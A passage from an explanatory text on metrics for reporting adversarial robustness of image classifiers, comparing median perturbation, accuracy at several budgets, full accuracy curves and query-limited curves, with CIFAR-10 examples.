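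*Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports the median beside clean accuracy and accuracy at a fixed budget. Results from Dong and colleagues show why this combination is useful. Under an iterative gradient attack on CIFAR-10, RSE had a higher median (0.018) than Convex, a defence with provable guarantees (0.016). At a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, Convex was more accurate, at 34.3% against 23.5% for RSE. Reporting both measures shows that the accuracy curves cross between 0.018 and 0.031, which neither measure would show alone.

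### Several budgets or the full curve

Accuracy at several budgets is easy to report and lets readers apply their own weights, as the two websites did, but it can still leave the area uncertain. For example, Model 1's accuracies of 94%, 77%, 52% and 12% at budgets of 0, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 are consistent with an AUAC up to 16/255 of anywhere from 38% to 69%. The widest gap between tested budgets, from 8/255 to 16/255, accounts for 20 points of this 31-point range, so one more test at 12/255 would narrow it most.

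The full curve removes that uncertainty and lets a reader calculate the AUAC, EVP, any quantile, and the accuracy at any budget. It doesn't include confidence, so it is not enough to calculate the hypervolume.

Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy at a fixed budget as the attacker uses more iterations or queries. Two defences may both fall to zero accuracy, but one after 10 iterations and the other after 100. This second curve matters most when the attacker can send the model only a limited number of pictures. Reporting a single budget with several query limits may then be more informative than reporting many budgets with unlimited queries.
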